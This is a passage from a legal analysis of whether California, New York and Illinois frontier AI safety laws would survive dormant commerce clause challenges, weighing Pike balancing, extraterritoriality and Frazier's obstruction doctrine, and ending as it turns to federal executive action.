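The safety-plan law is the most likely to be upheld. It applies because a company has chosen to sell in California, and it does not regulate how the company trains its model. Perault and Ramaswamy object that a disclosure rule can force a company in Seattle or Austin to publish information about decisions made and carried out entirely outside the state. That is true, but Proposition 12 was upheld even though it went further and regulated how much room Iowa farmers give their pigs.

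California's SB 53 is worded less carefully than this hypothetical law, because its definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company trained or sold the model. This probably won't invalidate SB 53, because California courts presume that a state statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. A judge could therefore require some connection to California before enforcing the law against a company.

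Like Proposition 12, the testing law makes a sale in California depend on how the product was made elsewhere, so courts would probably uphold it too. The developer might have to run the test during training in Texas, and customers in Ohio might get the same tested model, but it could avoid the law by not selling in California.

An opponent could point out that Cardozo, in the milk case, feared that states would next demand proof of fair wages before admitting goods from elsewhere. Kavanaugh's example of a $20 wage raises the same fear. But if test X measured whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it would address a danger that the product itself poses to Californians. California would then have a more direct interest than it had in the welfare of pigs in Iowa.

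California could still expose the testing law to legal challenge by drafting it badly. If the law allowed only laboratories in California to perform test X, a court might well find it discriminatory. If it penalized a Texas developer for a sale to an Ohio company whose app later reached California, the developer could invoke the Minnesota drug case. A safer version would cover only sales in California and protect a developer that had made reasonable efforts to keep an untested model out of the state.

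The permit law is the least likely to survive in court. A Texas company could train a model in Texas, sell it only to Texans and still need California's permission. The law closely resembles the Illinois takeover law in *MITE*, which required a Connecticut buyer to get the state's approval before it could buy shares from shareholders in other states. A company that sells in California has a weaker objection, but the permit would still cover its training runs for models it never intended to sell there.

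California's best argument would be that a dangerous model can harm Californians wherever the developer trains it, for example if a thief steals the weights and uses the model to attack a hospital in Fresno. States may sometimes punish people for out-of-state acts that cause harm inside the state. But a permit law applies before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, and it covers harmless models too. Arnold & Porter give a similar example, a North Dakota law on AI development, which they think is vulnerable if it reaches development outside the state. They say it is still unclear how much effect inside a state is enough.

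The San Francisco company is the hardest case, because its executives and engineers would make decisions in California about a training run in Texas. California has authority over people and companies within its territory, so a court might let it regulate those decisions.

As in Minnesota, a court could forbid enforcement of the permit law outside California and still let the state require permits for data centers within its borders. The legislature could also rewrite the law to forbid only the sale in California of models trained without a permit. A Texas company could then ignore the permit by giving up its California customers, so the new version would be much easier to defend against claims of extraterritoriality. But few large developers could do without their California customers, and most would apply for the permit.

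## Weighing a law's burden against its local benefit

A state law can fail Pike balancing even if it treats every company alike and regulates only sales inside the state. Most of the commerce clause case against the state frontier laws rests on this test, because it lets a company argue that a law burdens interstate commerce too much for the local benefit it provides.

### The melons from Parker

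Bruce Church, a produce company, spent more than $3 million turning desert near Parker, Arizona, into farmland, where it grew unusually good cantaloupes. It had no packing shed there, so it drove the melons 31 miles to its plant in Blythe, California, and shipped them under the California packer's name. In 1968 an Arizona official ordered the company to pack the melons before they left the state. A packing plant in Parker would have cost about $200,000 and taken many months to build, and the company stood to lose that year's crop, worth $700,000.

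According to FindLaw's text of *Pike v. Bruce Church*, Arizona wanted buyers to know that the company's high-quality melons came from Arizona. The state did not claim that the melons were unsafe or badly packed. Justice Potter Stewart called the state's interest "tenuous" and ruled for the company. Under his test, courts uphold an even-handed law that serves a legitimate local interest and affects interstate commerce only incidentally, unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". How much burden a court will tolerate depends on the local interest and on whether the state could serve it as well with less effect on interstate trade.

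The wording favors the state. The word "putative" lets a court start from the benefits the state expects, and a burden only somewhat larger than the benefit isn't "clearly excessive". Stewart also distinguished the melon order from safety laws, "where the propriety of local regulation has long been recognized". That distinction helps California, New York and Illinois, whose laws are about safety.

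### Counting the votes in *Ross*

The pork case left the test alive but in poor health. The justices disagreed about whether a court could weigh the benefits of roomier pens against farmers' costs, and about whether the farm groups had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. In the US Supreme Court's separate opinions, they divided like this:

| Justices | Could a court weigh the costs and benefits? | Had the farm groups plausibly alleged a substantial burden? | Vote on the dismissal |
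|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold it |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Uphold it |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Uphold it |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |
| Total | 6 yes, 3 no | 5 yes, 4 no | 5 to 4 to uphold |

The farm groups lost the case even though a majority of justices agreed with them on each question, because only four agreed with them on both.

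Gorsuch thought judges have no legal rule for comparing some people's money with other people's morals. He quoted Justice Antonin Scalia, who had compared the task to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Kavanaugh wrote that this part of Gorsuch's opinion, which Thomas and Barrett joined, would essentially overrule *Pike*.

Barrett's opinion is narrower. She accepted the test but thought that a court could not weigh Californians' moral objection to cruelty against dollars. If the two sides had been comparable, she would have let the case go on. That matters for AI because deaths and property damage are easier to weigh against money than cruelty is. Not every AI law has benefits that are so easy to compare. Estrada (2025) argues in *Artificial Authority* that laws like Colorado's AI Act, which covers systems used in hiring, lending and health care,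 invite scrutiny as burdens on interstate commerce. Much of that act's benefit is fairness, which Barrett might find as hard to weigh against dollars as the moral objection to cruelty.

### Why both sides can cite it

A company challenging a state frontier law can argue that six justices kept the *Pike* test and that five thought a 9.2 percent rise in production costs, together with the law's other effects, might be a substantial burden. The state can respond that California won, and that a majority found the farm groups' claim "well outside Pike's heartland" and urged "extreme caution" before a court blocks a state law on these grounds.

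Trial judges have the harder problem of deciding which opinion controls, as the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina describes in the Andreessen Horowitz podcast *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. When no single line of reasoning has a majority, lower courts look for a controlling opinion among the justices who voted for the result. Here that may be the four-justice view that the farm groups had not alleged a substantial burden, even though five justices rejected it. Kavanaugh, one of the five, also read that view as controlling.

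Participants in the AI debate have not always counted the justices' votes carefully. Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices did. They also write that the four dissenters would have invalidated the pork law, but those justices would only have sent the case back for further proceedings. Arnold & Porter makes the first mistake too, presenting a four-justice passage as the opinion of the Court. On the other side, Bullock relies on Gorsuch's statement that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives", which comes from a part of the opinion that only three justices joined.

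### Trains, mudguards and trucks

The Supreme Court has occasionally struck down state laws that seemed even-handed, and most of those laws regulated transport. The law in *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945) limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars. Railroads ran longer trains in other states, so they had to break them up to cross Arizona and reassemble them afterward. Arizona said that short trains were safer, but running more of them led to more accidents.

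In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois ban on ordinary straight truck mudguards, which at least 45 states allowed and Arkansas required. A truck could not legally drive from Arkansas into Illinois without changing its mudguards, which took two to four hours and could be dangerous. Gordon (1986) explains in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines, Inc* that the Court did not think the cost and safety problems alone were enough to strike down the ban. Illinois lost because its standard conflicted with those of other states.

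The Supreme Court had much fuller safety evidence in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp* (1981), which followed a 14-day trial. Iowa banned most 65-foot double-trailer trucks, which every other state in the West and Midwest allowed. A trucking company could use shorter trucks, detach the trailers and haul them through Iowa separately, or drive around the state. In one study, the company's single-trailer and double-trailer trucks had each covered 56 million miles on identical routes. The singles had 100 accidents and 27 injuries, the doubles had 106 accidents and 17 injuries, and each type had one fatal accident. Iowa could not produce a study showing a statistically significant safety difference.

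Iowa had also given its own residents exceptions, such as letting cities on the state line admit the long trucks. The state's transportation director conceded that the ban caused more accidents overall but said that most of them happened in other states. Four justices found that the safety benefit was illusory and the burden substantial. Two more voted against Iowa because they thought its real aim was to keep out through traffic.

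The amount of money at stake does not explain who won these cases:

| Case | Cost to business | Where the figure came from | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bibb* (1959) | $30 or more per vehicle, and up to $45,840 for one company | The trucking companies in the case | Struck down |
| *Pike* (1970) | About $200,000 for a packing plant | Both sides agreed on it | Struck down |
| *Kassel* (1981) | About $12.6 million a year | The trial record | Struck down |
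| *Ross* (2023) | $290 million to $348 million in new capital, and 9.2 percent more per pig | The farm groups' complaint, before any trial | Upheld |

Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap between the costs but does not change their order. Justice Stewart wrote in *Pike* that the nature of a burden is "more significant than its extent". Arizona lost because its law forced work into the state, and Illinois lost because no truck could comply with every state's rules.

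### Whether a model is like a truck

An opponent of the state laws could compare a frontier model to a freight train because it is expensive to alter, it serves every state at once, and thousands of other businesses depend on it. Defenders tend to overlook how *Kassel* strengthens this comparison. Iowa lost even though no state required 65-foot trucks, so a company could have obeyed every state's law by running short trucks everywhere. A challenger therefore does not need to find two state AI laws that contradict each other. Illinois could be in a position similar to Iowa's because it is the only state that requires an audit.

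Iowa could hold up a truckload of furniture going from Chicago to San Francisco only because the state lies between them. The comparison is weaker for a frontier model, which reaches Illinois because somebody there wants to use it. A developer that finds the Illinois audit intolerable can stop selling there and still serve Indiana and Missouri as before. Only a developer that has published its model's weights lacks that choice.

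The frontier laws also do little to delay a model's deployment. New York and Illinois come closest, because each bars a large developer from operating a frontier model until it has filed details of its ownership. On the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, the appellate lawyer William Jay conceded that having to file disclosures with a state before deploying a model "may not seem like a very large burden" and might not be a huge obstacle under balancing. He was more worried that a developer would need one state's permission to do business across the country, which is closer to an extraterritoriality argument.

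Gorsuch rejected a comparison of this kind, writing that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." He explained that the Court has only rarely ruled out all state regulation of a subject, and only when a lack of uniformity would impede the flow of goods. Frontier models don't seem to meet that standard, at least for now. They would come closer if one state required developers to remove certain material from a model's training and another required them to keep it, because no single model could then enter both states.

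### An investor's case and a think tank's reply

Perault and Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, make the fullest case under *Pike*. The firm invests in AI companies and would benefit if states regulated them less. The American Innovators Network, which commissioned the Arnold & Porter memo, also has a stake in the issue. These interests don't make the arguments wrong.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that safety protocols, audits and disclosures take money and staff away from building products. They think start-ups suffer most because many have no lawyer on staff. They also think the laws could make AI less safe if developers study remote catastrophes instead of fixing everyday faults. As for the benefit, they say that procedures and paperwork have no clear connection with safety, since a malicious developer could fill in all the forms and still sell a dangerous product.

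Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, replies that the claim is "legally meritless" and that the doubt about benefits is simply a policy judgment. New York's legislators considered whether the RAISE Act would make people safer and decided it would. Bullock thinks a federal judge would be unlikely to overrule them.

Bullock has the stronger argument, though for reasons other than the passage from Gorsuch. Under *Kassel*, a court should normally accept a legislature's view of how much safety is worth if the safety benefit is "not illusory". Iowa lost that deference only after a long trial showed that its law had no safety benefit and the law's exceptions showed favoritism. Publishing a safety framework is not obviously useless, because a legislature can reasonably expect some developers to test more carefully if they face a penalty for skipping a test they have publicly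 promised.

Perault and Ramaswamy's argument is also inconsistent. They say that the RAISE Act contained no provision that strengthened protection against harmful use, but they describe a duty to "implement appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they complain that the act could stop a developer from releasing a model at all. A law that can block the release of a dangerous model does more than require paperwork. They were writing in September 2025, before Governor Hochul negotiated a weaker version of the bill. Their criticism of its benefits fits the final act better, since that version sets no minimum safety standard, but their criticism of its burden fits less well.

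Their concern for start-ups is less persuasive now for the same reason. Developers below the revenue threshold are exempt from the audit and the safety framework, but they must still file the basic reports.

### What counts as a burden

Even the justices who believe in balancing disagree about what to weigh. Roberts separated the cost of complying from wider harm to the market. In *Bibb*, the price of new mudguards was a compliance cost, while hours of delay at the border were a market harm. In the pork case, he also counted the claims that farmers would have to comply even if they did not want to sell to California and that group housing would spread disease among pigs. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett would not treat harm to animals in other states as a burden on commerce.

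Under an AI law, an auditor's fee is a compliance cost. If one state's rule led developers to release models three months later everywhere, Chief Justice Roberts might well consider that a harm to the market. A challenger would still need evidence that the rule caused the delay.

A law's burden also depends on who pays for it. Gorsuch wrote that higher prices for Californians do not count against a law that Californians voted for. Perault and Ramaswamy respond that many people use AI models for free, so there is no price to raise, and a New York law might end free access nationwide. But a developer with half a billion dollars in revenue has paying customers and can spread the cost among them.

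Arnold & Porter lists the kinds of law that it considers most exposed under *Pike*:

- laws that a company cannot escape by leaving the state;
- laws that force one uniform method of production, so that a company cannot make a separate version for the state;
- laws whose costs a company cannot pass on to its customers;
- laws that cost customers in other states much more than customers at home.

The state frontier laws do not fit this list well. A developer can leave the state unless it publishes its weights. It could also write a separate safety framework for each state, though a single one is cheaper. A rule about pretraining would fit the second description much better. The firm thinks a *Pike* claim is relatively unlikely to succeed where a company can use location checks to separate its markets.

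### A worked example of compliance costs

Perault and Ramaswamy give no dollar figure for the state frontier laws, and the numbers they cite concern other rules. A California legislative committee judged that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, might cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, although it called the costs "unknown". That is a rough forecast of public agencies' spending, so it is weak evidence of developers' costs. A study of Europe's privacy law found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after the law took effect and large companies' by less than 5 percent. That law covers nearly every business that handles personal data, while the frontier laws cover a handful of developers.

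The following illustration therefore uses invented costs. Suppose that a large developer spends $10 million a year to comply with all three state laws:

- $6 million for 20 employees, at $300,000 each;
- $2.5 million for the Illinois audit;
- $1.5 million for outside lawyers, filings and the developer's share of the states' own costs.

The table compares that sum with the laws' revenue threshold and the approximate cost of two training runs. The last column gives the yearly spending that would equal the 9.2 percent increase alleged in *Ross*.

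| Yardstick | Amount | $10 million as a share | Spending that would reach 9.2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $500 million | 2 percent | $46 million |
| One training run at the 10^26 threshold | $225 million | 4.4 percent | $21 million |
| One training run the size of GPT-6 Astra | $2.1 billion | 0.5 percent | $193 million |

The smallest company subject to the heavier duties would have to spend more than four times the assumed amount on compliance before the cost, as a share of its revenue, matched the percentage by which Proposition 12 allegedly increased the cost of raising a pig. Compliance looks more burdensome when compared with the cost of a training run, but that comparison exaggerates the burden because a developer also pays for experiments, salaries and the computing that serves its customers.

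The comparison with pork is inexact in other ways. Farmers pay the extra cost on every pig, whereas a developer's compliance costs would grow much more slowly than its sales. A court should also count only the costs the laws add, and the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any state required it. The 9.2 percent figure is not a legal limit either, since four justices thought it too small to matter on the facts alleged and the other five never set a threshold.

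The result also depends on which law a company challenges. If the company already publishes a framework for California, New York's almost identical duty adds very little burden. It also adds little benefit, since New Yorkers can read the California version. The Illinois audit requirement adds more burden and more benefit, which makes it the most interesting target for a *Pike* claim.

### Whose safety counts

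The *Pike* test refers to "local" benefits, but most of the people a frontier law might protect live outside the state that passes it. California has about 12 percent of the country's population, so if its law prevented a pandemic, roughly seven-eighths of the American lives saved would be in other states.

In *Edgar v. MITE*, a case about an Illinois takeover law, a majority of the Supreme Court applied *Pike* and held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere, so their protection could not help justify the law. A judge who took the same approach to a California AI law would weigh its burden on the whole national market against the safety of Californians alone.

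California could make two replies. The first is that its own residents receive a large enough share of the benefit, because a virus or cyberattack that kills people in Nevada is likely to reach California, and the state cannot protect Fresno without also protecting Las Vegas. The second draws on *Kassel*, where the Court counted it against Iowa's ban that the ban pushed accidents onto neighboring states. If harming neighbors adds to a law's burden on commerce, protecting them should reduce it. A cyberattack that shut down banks or ports would itself considerably burden interstate commerce. The second reply seems fair, but a court would have to read *MITE* narrowly to accept it.

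### Pricing a small chance of disaster

Suppose that five large developers each spend the invented $10 million, or $50 million a year in total, and that a court values a life at $10 million, in the general range that federal agencies use. The law would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster by the following amounts:

| Disaster | Assumed harm | Reduction in yearly probability needed |
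|---|---|---|
| An attack that kills 50 people | $500 million | 1 in 10 |
| A cyberattack that destroys $1 billion in property | $1 billion | 1 in 20 |
| An epidemic that kills 100,000 people | $1 trillion | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same epidemic, counting only the 12,000 deaths in California | $120 billion | About 1 in 2,400 |

Nobody knows whether a published safety framework lowers the chance of an epidemic by 1 in 2,400, by ten times that, or not at all. If the laws prevent only incidents close to the statutory minimum, their costs probably exceed their benefits, but if they have even a slight effect on the worst incidents, their benefits far exceed their costs. The result therefore depends on which kind of disaster a judge considers, and judges have no legal rule for choosing one.

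In *Kassel*, the judges could look at accident records covering 112 million miles, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The outcome therefore depends on which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under *Pike* that is normally the challenger, who must show that the law's burden is clearly excessive relative to its local benefit, so a state could win even if the burden somewhat exceeded the benefit. Justice William Brennan, who wrote separately in *Kassel*, would have asked only whether lawmakers could rationally have believed that a law would serve its purpose.

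Under such deference, a legislature could defend almost any rule by naming a large enough disaster. Justice Lewis Powell warned in *Kassel* that "the incantation of a purpose" to protect health or safety does not save a law. A sensible judge might ask for a plausible account of how the required step reduces the risk, and be more demanding as the burden grows. A duty to publish a test result would need little support, while a rule that delayed every new model by a year would need much more.

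The Illinois audits may supply some of the missing evidence after 2028. If auditors often find that developers skipped tests they had promised to run, Illinois will have concrete findings to show a court. Several years of clean reports would help a challenger argue that the audit's burden outweighs its benefit, though Illinois could answer that developers kept their promises because they knew an auditor was coming.

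## Arguments from the equality of the states and from national interests

An opponent of a state frontier AI law could object that California, for example, has no right to make rules for Ohio, even if the law favors no local company, applies only to sales inside the state and costs little to obey. Lawyers have looked for a constitutional basis for this objection outside the usual dormant commerce clause tests.

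### Equal states, unequal markets

Frazier argues that all states have the same authority and that it ends at their borders. He thinks a developer can afford only one training run, so he concludes that a California rule on training governs Ohioans who never consented to it. Virginia had about 20 percent of the population at the founding but no more authority over national affairs than Delaware. New York once charged a fee to every ship that passed through its waters, and Frazier sees rules made by a state with a huge economy as a similar abuse.

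The Stanford law professor Michael McConnell, who helped draft the US Chamber of Commerce's brief in the pork case, has the same concern. In *From Prof. Michael McConnell (Stanford) on the Dormant Commerce Clause*, he warns that a few very large states can impose their rules on everyone unless the Supreme Court steps in. This concern remains even when companies choose to follow those rules everywhere. Writing about European rules, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that a company has not consented if it complies because it fears losing a market. The company's customers in other states, such as Ohio, have even less say in the rules than the company does.

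The states have equal authority but unequal influence. Vermont may pass the same law as California, though Vermont's law will change fewer national products because the state has fewer customers. If a court struck down California's law because of its larger national effect and upheld an identical one in Vermont, California would have less authority than Vermont.

The cases behind Frazier's language about equality give his argument little support. In *Coyle v. Smith* (1911), the Supreme Court refused to let Congress dictate where Oklahoma put its capital. In *Kansas v. Colorado* (1907), Kansas complained that Colorado's farmers were taking too much water from the Arkansas River. The Court declared that each state "stands on the same level with all the rest" but dismissed the suit, though it left Kansas free to sue again if its losses grew. The best-known modern case, *Shelby County v. Holder*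 (2013), concerned an act of Congress that put some states under special voting rules.

The principle of state equality could matter more for a law that regulates outsiders directly. In a footnote to the pork decision, the US Supreme Court cited *Shelby County* while discussing whether the Illinois takeover case was really about the territorial limits of state power. The principle could therefore strengthen an argument against the hypothetical permit law, but it adds little to one against a rule about models sold to Californians.

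States have also long shaped national markets without losing their authority. Publishers have written schoolbooks with Texas in mind because it buys so many. Delaware, with about 0.3 percent of the population, writes the corporate law that governs most of the country's largest companies.

### Subjects that need one rule

An 1803 Pennsylvania law required ships using the port of Philadelphia to take a local pilot. The penalty for refusing was half the pilot's fee, which went to a fund for distressed pilots and their families. When the port sued Aaron Cooley for the money, he argued that only Congress could regulate shipping.

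The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1852). Justice Benjamin Curtis wrote that giving Congress power over commerce does not by itself take that power away from the states. However, some subjects are "in their nature national, or admit only of one uniform system", and those belong to Congress alone. Pilotage was not one of them, because harbors differ and the first Congress had left the regulation of pilots to the states in 1789.

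Justice John McLean dissented because he expected a patchwork of state rules. Louisiana was already charging some steamboats $3,000 to $4,000 a year to moor at New Orleans, and he asked what would stop the other states along the Mississippi and the Ohio from making their own rules.

Frazier puts the development of frontier models among the national subjects, but *Cooley* gives judges no way to sort national subjects from local ones. Levy (1986) observes in *Cooley v. Board of Wardens of Port of Philadelphia* that judges could manipulate the test to strike down state laws. Much depends on how a lawyer describes the subject. "Training frontier models" sounds national, while "warning a state's emergency agency about a danger to its residents" sounds local, and the state frontier laws contain more of the second. Curtis also had evidence of what Congress thought about pilots, whereas Congress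 has enacted no comparable judgment that frontier AI needs a single rule.

### National security and foreign affairs

Frazier also argues that because AI makes bioweapons easier to build, only the national government may regulate frontier models. He compares the danger to wars and contagions. Contagions are an awkward example because in 1824 Chief Justice John Marshall counted quarantine laws among the states' powers. A danger to the whole country also endangers the people of each state, and states have their own laws against terrorism.

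Opponents have better precedents when a state interferes with foreign policy. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that barred heirs in other countries from inheriting unless their country gave Americans similar rights and would let the heirs keep the money. Oregon had applied the law to heirs in East Germany. The Court struck it down because it led state judges to pass judgment on communist governments, even though the federal government had not complained that the law disturbed its diplomacy.

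*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the frontier laws because it involved disclosure. California required insurers doing business there to disclose details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could claim on them. President Clinton meanwhile agreed with Germany on a compensation fund and a voluntary process for handling claims. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that California's law interfered with the President's diplomacy.

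A state law that requires only disclosure can therefore still be preempted. But in *Garamendi* the president had made an agreement with a foreign government about the same claims, and the Court has since read the case narrowly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas criminal procedure, even though the memorandum was meant to carry out an international court's judgment.

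SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not single out any foreign country, and a general wish to stay ahead of China is not an agreement with another country. The argument would be stronger if the president agreed with China to keep certain weapons-related tests of AI models secret and a state then required developers to publish them. Even then, the current laws would probably avoid a conflict because they let developers redact security information.

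### The clauses Kavanaugh named

Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately in the pork case, and no other justice joined him. He named three more clauses that might limit laws like Proposition 12 but took no position on whether a challenge under any of them would succeed:

- The Import-Export Clause forbids states to put "Imposts or Duties" on imports without Congress's consent. Since 1869 the Court has applied it only to goods from abroad, which Justices Scalia and Thomas thought might be a mistake. Even if they were right, a duty to publish a safety plan is not a tax.
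- The Privileges and Immunities Clause entitles citizens of one state to the privileges of citizens in the others. South Carolina lost a case under it in 1948 after charging outside shrimpers $2,500 a boat and its own residents $25. The Court has long held that corporations are not citizens under this clause, so OpenAI could not rely on it.
- The Full Faith and Credit Clause requires states to respect one another's laws. Ohio expressly allowed pig pens that California's rule forbade, and Kavanaugh suggested that this might protect Ohio farmers. By the same reasoning, Texas could authorize developers to train models without a safety plan and so undercut California's law. California would ask why a Texas statute should decide what companies may sell to Californians.

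Kavanaugh drew on a brief by 26 states for further examples of laws that might follow Proposition 12. One state might ban fruit picked by people in the country illegally, and another might ban goods from companies that do, or do not, pay for employees' abortions. In *Supreme Court Limits Challenges to State Laws and Regulatory Authority*, the law firm Winston & Strawn tells businesses to consider all three clauses. The full faith and credit argument looks the most usable for frontier developers, but it would need a conflicting law in another state.

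### Frazier's obstruction doctrine

In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) tries to combine these ideas into one rule. He argues that a state may burden interstate commerce but not obstruct it, and he thinks courts have applied this rule for more than a century without naming it.

Frazier draws three tests from the Supreme Court's decision in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington refused because its officials thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis ruled for Buck, finding that the main purpose of Washington's law was not safety or care of the roads but "the prohibition of competition". Each of Frazier's tests is based on a fault that Brandeis found.

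| Test | Washington's fault in *Buck* | A later case Frazier cites | His application to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access: a state may not shut outsiders out of a national market | It chose who could use the highway, not how they used it | *Great A&P Tea v. Cottrell* (1976): Mississippi refused sound Louisiana milk because the states had no reciprocal agreement | SB 1047, which would have made doing business in California depend on its rules wherever development took place |
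| Uniformity: a state may not fragment a subject that needs one rule | It judged whether interstate competition was adequate, a federal matter | *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), on train lengths | The RAISE Act, and county bans on data centers |
| Federal initiatives: a state may not hinder a sustained national effort | It restricted a highway that Congress had helped pay for | *Kassel* (1981), on long trucks | The internet, the power grid and other digital infrastructure |

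Frazier wants courts to ask first whether a state law undermines the conditions for a working union, such as free movement of goods and protection from rules made by other states' legislators. They would then turn to the dormant commerce clause questions of discrimination and burden. Frazier's doctrine would give Congress no new powers, so if a court struck down a state law that Congress had no power to replace, there would be no rule at all. Frazier accepts that result.

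Frazier anticipates the objection that *Buck* is itself a dormant commerce clause case. If the pork decision weakened that clause, relabeling the reasoning in *Buck* may not save it, just as *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which struck down a limit on bakers' hours, did not survive once the Court had abandoned the theory behind it. Frazier answers that the pork decision questioned whether judges can weigh moral interests against economic ones, but left the principles of market access and uniformity intact. He adds that the doctrine also rests on other provisions, including the Privileges and Immunities Clause and the Guarantee Clause, which promises every state a republican form of government.

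Frazier is right that the older transport cases survived. But nearly all his cases are commerce clause cases, so they give a judge little reason to strike down a law that the existing tests would uphold. The other two clauses add little, because one does not protect corporations and courts have generally refused to enforce the other. Frazier also quotes an instruction from the Constitutional Convention that Congress should legislate where the states are "separately incompetent". That instruction concerned the powers of Congress, not the power of courts to strike down state laws, and the drafters replaced the phrase with a list of powers.

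Two other road cases are harder for him to explain. In the Supreme Court's *George W. Bush & Sons Co. v. Maloy*, decided on the same day as *Buck*, Maryland had kept a freight company off roads built without federal aid. Brandeis reached the same result, so the federal money in *Buck* was not essential. This weakens the federal-initiatives test. Justice James McReynolds dissented in both cases, arguing that the states had spent enormous sums on their roads and had to protect them.

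In *Bradley v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1933), the Court let Ohio keep a trucker off a congested highway. Frazier calls this a likely misstep because the state had studied only 2.5 miles of road. But Brandeis, who wrote both opinions, explained that Ohio had refused the trucker to prevent accidents, whereas Washington had refused Buck to prevent competition. The state frontier laws look much more like Ohio's decision.

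The paper is weakest where Frazier applies his argument to the RAISE Act. He claims that a developer cannot train models that meet both New York's and California's demands. But the duties he lists concern publishing and reporting, which don't require a developer to change its training. SB 1047 fits his argument better, because it would have regulated training. But he faults it for making market access depend on meeting the state's standards, which every product standard does, including the pork rule that the Supreme Court upheld.

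No court has adopted the doctrine. Frazier presents it as a starting point and admits that each test rests on a handful of cases.

### Who has to persuade Congress

Ohioans cannot vote in California, but they elect members of Congress, which can override California's law. Pork producers had backed at least four failed bills by 2019, and Justice Gorsuch suspected that they had gone to court because a few judges seemed easier to persuade than a majority of Congress. Congress has resolved this kind of problem before. After states on opposite sides of a shared waterway made conflicting pilot rules, it passed an 1837 law letting a ship use a pilot licensed by either state.

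Frazier replies that Congress's silence does not authorize states to regulate. Congress had declined an invitation to regulate train lengths before *Southern Pacific*, and the Court struck down Arizona's limit anyway. He is right about that case, but *Cooley* shows that states are not barred from regulating just because Congress has been silent.

A better reason for judges to intervene appears in *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a post on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog. It quotes Ernest Brown, who wrote in 1957 that Congress has no regular occasion to review state laws, so inertia favors local interests. His argument explains how an obscure milk rule might escape notice, but it is less convincing for frontier AI, which Congress has debated repeatedly.

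If courts uphold the state laws, developers need a majority in Congress to remove them, but the states likewise need a majority to restore any laws that courts strike down. Under the strictest version of Frazier's argument, even a majority might not be enough for the states. Congress may lift limits that come from the commerce clause, but it is much less clear that it could waive the equality of the states or the consent of the governed. A rule based on those principles could also threaten California's exception for car exhaust and any federal minimum standard that let large states demand more.

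### Other laws the doctrine would reach

Frazier applies his tests beyond AI. He would strike down New York's climate superfund law, which seeks $75 billion from fossil fuel companies. He also says hundreds of counties cannot be free to ban data centers, even though zoning is among the most local government functions and many conservatives defend local control of it.

Other popular laws would be at risk. Gorsuch pointed out that many states ban the sale of horsemeat for human consumption, and some ban fireworks or plastic bags. Florida and Texas ban lab-grown meat. Each ban closes a market to sellers from other states more completely than SB 53 does. The court order Florida has requested to halt new OpenAI models would interfere with a national training run far more than the RAISE Act would. A state ban on Chinese AI models would close a market and express a position on foreign policy, so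 it would be easier to challenge than any of the three frontier laws.

The uniformity test could also rule out state laws that help developers. If frontier training needs a single national rule, Texas should not be able to write its own rule shielding developers from lawsuits. Frazier could answer that such a law obstructs nobody, but it might leave an Ohioan harmed by a Texas company's model with no remedy in a Texas court.

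## What the executive branch and the courts have done so far

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws. Agencies can sue, withhold money, or argue that an existing federal statute overrides a state's rule. Since the order, the Justice Department has joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and filed a brief in another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed both suits and a third in California. The three cases concern laws on bias, training data and fake nude images, not the state frontier laws, but they give some idea of how a challenge to SB 53 might go.

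### What Trump told the agencies to do

In the order, Trump complains that states are creating a patchwork of 50 different sets of rules, forcing "ideological bias" into AI models, and sometimes regulating beyond their borders (Federal Register, 2025). The only state law he singles out is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

| Task | Agency | Statute the order cites | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
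| Sue over state AI laws | Justice Department | None | Task Force by January 10, 2026 |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 47 U.S.C. 902(b), on telecommunications policy | March 11, 2026 |
| Deny leftover broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)-(f), on broadband grants | Policy notice by March 11, 2026 |
| Consider similar conditions on other grants | All agencies with discretionary grants | None | None |
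| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | None | Start within 90 days of the Commerce list |
| Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 15 U.S.C. 45, on unfair and deceptive practices | March 11, 2026 |

Trump also asked advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. Those recommendations could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. The child safety exception covers only the recommendations, so the order does not stop the Justice Department from challenging a child safety law in court. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), describes the exception more broadly, as carving child safety out of the federal preemption efforts.

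### The AI Litigation Task Force

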